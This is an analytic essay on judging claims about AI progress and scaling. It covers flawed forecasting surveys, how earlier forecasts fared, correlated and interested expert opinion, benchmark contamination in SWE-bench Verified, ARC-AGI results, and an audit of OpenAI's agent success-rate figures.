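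A subtler problem affected the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched with 339 experts. One question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent, but it had actually asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality.

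Those are different quantities. Suppose an expert is sure that 23 percent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, 28 percent the slow one and 49 percent the moderate one. The expert sees no chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, but under its original wording the institute would have reported a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected its white paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics pointed out the error.

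Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, also objected to making people choose among only three scenarios. The rapid scenario included AI compressing years of mathematical research into days, which happened in 2026, but a respondent who expected only that part of the scenario could not record that forecast.

In June 2026, LEAP asked its panelists when AGI would arrive and which factors would enable or block it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This is the closest thing to a repeat of the AAAI question, but it isn't the same as asking whether scaling is enough, so the answers can't show whether the 76 percent has fallen.

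Forecasts also depend on which experts are asked. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* surveyed several groups in 2012 and 2013. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence, while the 100 most cited AI researchers gave 2050. In a poll at a 2006 conference marking AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41 percent said computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years.

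### How earlier forecasts turned out

Dreyfus underestimated AI progress in chess, and the Wharton team underestimated it on time horizons. Most forecasters who gave numbers for exams and benchmarks also expected too little. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score an AI model would reach a year later on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent, and the best model scored 50.3 percent.

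In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Three of the questions asked how well AI would do on specific benchmarks by mid-2025. A fourth asked whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July of that year. The table shows the average probability each group assigned to each actual outcome.

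| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts forecast the four results better than the superforecasters did, but neither group did well. Faster progress in language models caused all four results, so each group's errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000.

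Longer-range forecasts about mathematics missed by decades. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, the median estimate was that AI could match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard exam for undergraduates, by about 2050. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that one of its models scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90.

The same researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. In November 2026, an AI researcher who had thought about such questions for years still thought this was a year away. Steinhardt's forecasters also overestimated how well networks would recognize images altered to fool them, expecting 70.4 percent when the result was 66.6 percent. Patel admits to a bigger error. If he had seen Gemini 3, Google's model of late 2025, in 2020, he would have believed it could automate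 half of all knowledge work.

AI has mostly passed tests sooner than people expected and taken longer than they expected to do physical or ordinary paid work. If AGI means doing most economically valuable work, AI's faster-than-forecast progress in mathematics is a weak reason to expect AGI sooner than experts do.

Some forecasts are too vague to score. In a 2026 interview with Patel, Terence Tao predicted that human-AI hybrids would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer". Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, which seems to contradict this. But people still chose the problems, and "dominate" could refer to theory-building as well as proofs.

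### Who changed their minds, and why

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected AGI within a decade or two rather than sooner, mainly because models couldn't learn on the job. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model to do that. Patel argued that human workers don't need a special training program for each small task, and that most jobs involve a great many such tasks. He also thought it "super implausible" that automated AI researchers would solve the learning problem if they lacked a child's ability to learn.

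Eleven months later Patel (2026) accepted a version of that argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. An important reason was progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI.

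Patel stands by his original objection. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that models still lack basic learning abilities and that a system like GPT-6 cannot automate all white-collar work. But he has changed his mind about whether AI research requires those abilities. He now thinks much of it consists of combining known ideas and keeping whatever measurably works, which models do well in mathematics. A researcher friend of his argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas already in circulation.

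The comparison with mathematics is the weakest part of this argument. Lean can check a proof with little compute, but testing a new training method may take a large training run, because small experiments can be misleading.

A skeptic on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, suspected that much recent progress was an illusion produced by overfitting to benchmarks, and predicted that METR's measurements would reveal this before time horizons reached eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. The writer conceded a bet to Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and now considers very short timelines more likely than not. The writer had underestimated how far reasoning models could scale, and had doubted that the techniques behind text prediction would also make reinforcement learning work. The writer still found original insights from language models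 unconvincing, and worried about having changed position too much.

Another LessWrong writer moved in the opposite direction. After seeing GPT-3.5 in 2022, the writer couldn't imagine further progress that stopped short of superintelligence. Two and a half years later, the writer called everything since GPT-3.5 window dressing, including the models' growing skill at mathematical puzzles. Patel looked at a later part of the same trend and concluded nearly the opposite.

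Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, kept his longer timeline after the proofs of 2026. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 percent.

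Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what happens if AI takes over AI research while the supply of computing power and data stays roughly fixed. Kokotajlo expects each improvement to speed up the next. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that this would continue for many orders of magnitude. The proofs are barely relevant to that doubt, because proving a theorem doesn't require large training experiments. Even so, Erdil may now expect AGI sooner than he once did. In 2025 Patel titled an episode with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which would mean AGI arrives around 2055.

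The gap between 20 and 50 percent is also smaller than it sounds. By Bayes' theorem, Erdil would move from 20 to 50 percent after one observation that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The next year may provide such an observation, because their forecasts differ. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

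### Counting opinions that share a source

Many other people revised their forecasts in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time* and says many were responding to the same METR report, though he also found many skeptics. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) describes moving further toward short timelines after hearing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on Patel's podcast.

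People who read the same reports and listen to one another tend to make the same mistakes. If n people's errors have an average correlation of r, the average of their opinions is worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent opinions. With 475 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about ten. A large survey therefore measures what a field thinks quite precisely, but it is much weaker evidence that the field is right.

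Readers also risk counting the same evidence twice. Someone who has already raised their estimate because of the proofs should raise it by less on learning that the proofs changed Patel's mind. His reversal adds only that the proofs impressed a well-informed person who had argued the other side.

### Experts with a stake

In *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025), Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, tells AFP that AI companies have made big investments that "have to pay off". Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge offers a more innocent explanation, that people who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to take jobs at the companies. If so, they were optimistic before the companies paid them, but company staff are still an unrepresentative sample.

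Academics have interests too, since a researcher who has spent a career on symbolic methods would like them to be necessary. When few AAAI respondents said that reasoning requires guaranteed correctness, the chapter suggested that the field should better communicate the success of formal methods. Professional forecasters likewise have an interest in whether AI will replace them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes a summary that called superforecasters "bullish" about AI beating their benchmark.

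A claim is less informative when the speaker has an interest in making it, though it may still be true. Suppose a company's chief executive would announce that AGI is near 95 percent of the time if it were, and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that AGI was near should raise that estimate to only about 23 percent after the announcement. A statement against the speaker's interest can be more informative. Erdil works for a company that is trying to build AGI and still gives a median forecast of 2040. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he said that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI, but he also had a rival research program to promote.

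Company researchers have evidence that outsiders lack, such as results from unreleased models and from experiments at different scales. This is the best reason to listen to them, and publishing the results would be more useful than another forecast. But Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training, in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

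## Standards for judging a scaling claim

People have to agree on what to measure before they can settle whether AI is ahead of schedule. In November 2026, two writers compared new data from AI companies with the scenario *AI 2027* and reached opposite conclusions. Naam calculated that the scenario's AI could complete tasks more than 100 times as long as those agents completed in real work at OpenAI and Google. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought events were several months ahead of the scenario, because METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. They could both be right, because Naam measured the tasks agents complete 80 percent of the time, while Mowshowitz was writing about the speed of research.

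### What a claim should contain

A scaling claim is testable if the claim and its evidence include:

1. a named method and resource, and the changes that would make it a different method
2. a measurable end point, with a success rate and a date or budget
3. results at several scales, with everything else held fixed
4. a forecast published before the test
5. problems that neither the system nor its developers have seen
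6. every attempt, including the failures
7. the full cost, including human help
8. an observation that would count against the claim.

An end point that seems measurable can still leave a lot of room for argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research work, some of which would take an expert a few days. That definition includes no success rate, so a system could arguably meet it by finishing either one or nine in ten such tasks, though a lab would use those two systems very differently.

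The same report shows why human help should be counted among the resources used. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A success rate that includes those tasks measures how well a person and an agent work together. That may be what a company wants to know, but it isn't evidence about what the agent can do alone.

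Results at several scales help to show why a system succeeds. David Chapman, a former AI researcher, complains in *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* that papers often report only what percentage a type of program got right on a type of task. Without a hypothesis about the cause, he argues, this isn't a scientific experiment. Finding the cause means testing many variants of the program on many variants of the task. Most projects can't run that many tests, so the field has to run the rest. He blames the collapse of the rule-based AI of the 1950s to 1980s on researchers who put off strenuous tests of their theories for decades. Nearly all the theories turned out to be false.

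*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical paper by Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen, explains why advance forecasts are rare. It divides rigor into three kinds: conceptual (clear terms), epistemic (results that people can reproduce, predict and explain) and operational (systems that work reliably). Modern AI researchers have put operational rigor first. They usually start from something that works, try changes and keep what helps, instead of testing a prediction they made beforehand. They do find regularities. For example, more computing power tends to improve performance. But these regularities mostly hold in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity covers both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit.

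Nguyen also distinguishes between getting similar numbers when an experiment is repeated and reaching the same conclusion when the setup changes. An experiment may meet the first standard but not the second. A scaling claim has to meet the second, because the next model will never have quite the same setup as the last. A working system is no less useful for lacking a theory, but without one it is hard to know where the system will stop working.

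A collection of successes, such as the ten mathematics problems OpenAI announced in August, doesn't establish a success rate. OpenAI describes its case studies of GPT-5 in science as "curated illustrations" and warns that they aren't a systematic sample.

### Predictions that scaling will fail

Skeptics should also specify a test, a budget and a date. The position that no amount of training will produce human-level cognition, which van Rooij repeated in 2026, includes none of these, so its holders can maintain it after any result short of undisputed AGI.

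A skeptic who relies on a failed test also has to show that the system had a fair chance, because the failure may come from the setup. *SWE-bench Verified* describes how Epoch AI tests models on fixing bugs in real software. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the computing environment, the limits on how much text models could process, and the program that connects models to the test. The same models then scored significantly higher, so the earlier scores had understated what they could do. A fair test of a claim about models with tools gives them tools and allows the budget the claim specifies. It also includes only problems that have solutions, which some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles did not.

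Both sides could predict the result of the same test. The test might consist of 200 unpublished software projects that each take a professional a month. A believer might predict that by the end of 2027 a system built with current methods will complete at least 100 of them, spending at most $1,000 on each. A skeptic might predict fewer than 40. A result of 130 would refute the skeptic's prediction, 25 would refute the believer's, and 70 would refute both.

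### SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well AI could program. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier test, with 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. The model reads a description of a problem and the code from before people fixed it, then writes a fix. The fix has to pass every automatic test used to grade it, and the model never sees those tests.

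In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. This suggested that models might be nearing a limit, so OpenAI examined the test. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 percent of these problems had serious flaws. Some tests required details that a programmer couldn't have known. One rejected any solution without a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for work outside the description, including one case where the description covered a single bug but the tests required fixes for three.

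About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the test, are flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent. A model that solved every problem except the flawed ones would score about 84 percent, so the best models had little room left to improve.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly request, and the model's written reasoning showed that the parameter came from its memory of a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from three companies about the test, and all of them could reproduce parts of the problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the exact fix.

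Leaked answers raise scores and unfair tests lower them, so a model that scores 80 percent could be better or worse at programming than its score suggests. The slowdown that a skeptic took for a limit on scaling may have been a limit of the test, and the last six points that a believer credited to better programming may have come from better memory. OpenAI's audit doesn't show how many points each model gained from leaks, and its 59.4 percent applies only to problems that o3 found hard. Still, the audit led OpenAI to stop reporting the score and ask other developers to do the same.

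Replacing a test once isn't enough. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. They suggest putting organizations outside the AI companies in charge, adding new questions every month, having programs generate questions during the test, and keeping some questions under strict access controls. New questions make scores harder to compare over time, since one month's set may be easier than the last. Testers can address this by also giving the new questions to older models.

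### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests, which began in 2019, so that memorized skill would help little. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and most of the puzzles are easy for people.

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88 percent, at an estimated cost of $4,500 per puzzle. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 96 percent at about $7 per puzzle. The score rose by eight points while the cost fell more than 600-fold, so a chart of scores alone would not show most of the progress.

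ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that were still manageable for people but harder for machines. The public release of OpenAI's o3 scored about 3 percent. Less than a year later, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85 percent, at about $14 per puzzle. The early scores show that success on the first version hadn't carried over to slightly different puzzles, though the later ones show that this wasn't a lasting barrier. The later scores don't show whether models had become better at new problems in general or only at this kind of puzzle, because developers can train models on similar puzzles even if they never see the ones in the test. OpenAI, for example, had trained the o3 preview on most of the public practice set.

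ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids of earlier versions with small interactive games without instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what the goal is. Frontier models scored below 1 percent at first. OpenAI later raised GPT-5.6's score and efficiency by changing two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from step to step, and the other condensed its history when it grew too long. Part of the low score had therefore come from how people ran the model, so an ARC-AGI-3 result is hard to interpret without knowing those settings and the cost.

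### Names and units

Many benchmarks have names that overstate what they measure. Solving ARC-AGI, for example, does not make a model an AGI. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Many were meant to measure something broad, such as reasoning, but lacked a clear and agreed definition of it. Only about 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models, so a small lead on the others could easily have been luck.

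METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), partly because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores is unclear. Hours of human work are easier to interpret than points on a test, although horizons on METR's tasks don't carry over directly to ordinary work.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic difficulty that nobody has a unit of AI ability that represents the same amount anywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Suppose three successive models score 20, 50 and 60 percent on an easy test and 1, 5 and 40 percent on a hard one. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but after the second model, progress slowed sharply on the easy test and sped up sharply on the hard one. Neither test is wrong, so the scores alone can't show whether progress in general is speeding up or slowing down.

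This is a serious problem for claims about "diminishing returns" or "exponential progress" in intelligence. It matters much less for a claim with a definite end point. For example, we can check whether a system completed 100 of 200 projects without knowing whether the step from 90 to 100 was as big as the step from 10 to 20.

### An audit of OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete the work its researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. A task counts as completed only if no human intervened.

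The figures meet some of the standards well. They include failures, and the tasks come from current research, so agents are much less likely to have memorized the answers than on a public test. The end point excludes human help. But the figures compare two dates rather than two amounts of any resource. OpenAI introduced new models between March and October, and its researchers spent more on running them. The median researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. The rise from 23 to 46 percent is therefore evidence about OpenAI's whole effort, and we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from scaling.

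The overall success rate may not even show how much the agents improved, because researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, as OpenAI warns. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers assigned only these two kinds of task, and the share that involved monitoring rose from zero to 39 percent, the overall success rate would rise from 25 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents.

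A shift that large is unlikely, but OpenAI's September report found that monitoring was one of the uses that had grown most since January. It also found that researchers were delegating more complex work, which would have the opposite effect and hide some of the improvement.

The grading adds further uncertainty. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. OpenAI has since updated its method. If the new figures also leave out unclear cases, and these make up 30 percent of all tasks, the true success rate behind the published 46 percent could be between 32 and 62 percent. Separately, if the classifier misjudged one success in ten and one failure in ten, the published rates of 23 and 46 percent would correspond to true rates of 16 and 45 percent, and agents would have improved almost threefold instead of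 twofold.

Even if both figures are exact, very different curves pass through them. The table extends three of these curves for the two-to-four-hour tasks, in seven-month steps.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | May 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 23% | 46% | 69% | 92% |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% | 23% | 46% | 71% | 87% |
| Curve that levels off at 55% | 23% | 46% | 52% | 54% |

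The straight line adds 23 points every seven months and passes 100 percent early in 2028, so it must eventually fail. The logistic curve multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9 in each period. In the third curve, the distance to the ceiling shrinks from 32 points to 9 and keeps shrinking by the same proportion each period. Such a ceiling could arise if nearly half the tasks were impossible as stated, or needed a skill the agents lacked and weren't acquiring.

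One more measurement in May 2027 could distinguish the ceiling from the other two curves. With 100 tasks, the standard error would be about five points, and the ceiling's prediction is at least 17 points from the others. Distinguishing the straight line from the logistic curve would take over 2,000 tasks, because they differ by only two points in May. With the longer tasks, about 120 would be enough for a difference of two standard errors, because starting from 13 and 35 percent, a straight line reaches 57 percent in May and a logistic curve reaches 66. These sample sizes assume that the mix of tasks stays the same and that tasks succeed or fail independently.

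To find out which curve is right, and what is causing it, outsiders would need:

- monthly success rates for each kind of task, with the number of tasks and the share of unclear outcomes
- results for the March and October agents on the same private set of tasks
- success rates at several budgets for the same agent, with the cost of each completed task
- human checks of a random sample of the classifier's decisions
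- a forecast for May 2027, published beforehand, with a range outside which OpenAI would admit it was wrong.

Comparing companies would also require a common definition. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they take people and relies partly on ratings by Claude itself. OpenAI's 46 percent and Anthropic's 26 percent therefore don't show that OpenAI's agents are better.

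### Decisions that can't wait

One objection to these standards is that they take too long to meet. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years, and that annual assessments would then come too late to inform decisions. A government that waited for results at several scales, on fresh problems, with every failure reported, might not get its proof until after AGI had arrived.

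Most of the standards take little time to meet, though. Anyone can name a method, an end point and a refuting observation in an afternoon, and publish a forecast the same day. Running the same model at several budgets may take days or weeks. Only training new models at several scales takes much longer, and people who have to decide sooner can say that this evidence is missing and widen their estimates.

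Sometimes evidence is missing because outsiders can't see it, rather than because it takes time to gather. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8 times the historical rate. The Rundown AI points out that METR didn't run a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. A controlled experiment might take months, but Anthropic could show the redacted evidence to a regulator immediately.

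People can also act before a claim meets the standards, since the evidence they need depends on the stakes. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its model Astra to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence suggested that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattack. In the following week, the number of chips working on reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, according to OpenAI's September report. Researchers moved other models onto most of the idle chips, making up for about 85 percent of the fall. The restriction wasted little computing power and was easy to reverse, so preliminary evidence was enough.

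Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which observations should make planners reconsider. Their two examples are AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Such triggers let people prepare before anyone has proved a claim about AGI, but like those claims, they need precise end points. METR's November update found that the best models succeed about half the time on some tasks that take a person a week, while OpenAI's agents finish about a third of their assigned four-to-eight-hour tasks. Whether AI is close to the first trigger depends on whose tasks count and how often it has to succeed, and planners who don't settle this beforehand will argue about the definition when they should be acting.

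Planners can also act on several forecasts at once. Suppose a lab is deciding how many people should review its agents' work next May. If it would need 20 more reviewers at a success rate of 52 percent and 30 more at 70 percent, it should hire 20 now, because every curve in the table implies a need for at least that many. It can then test the agents on 100 new tasks in the spring before deciding whether to hire the other ten.
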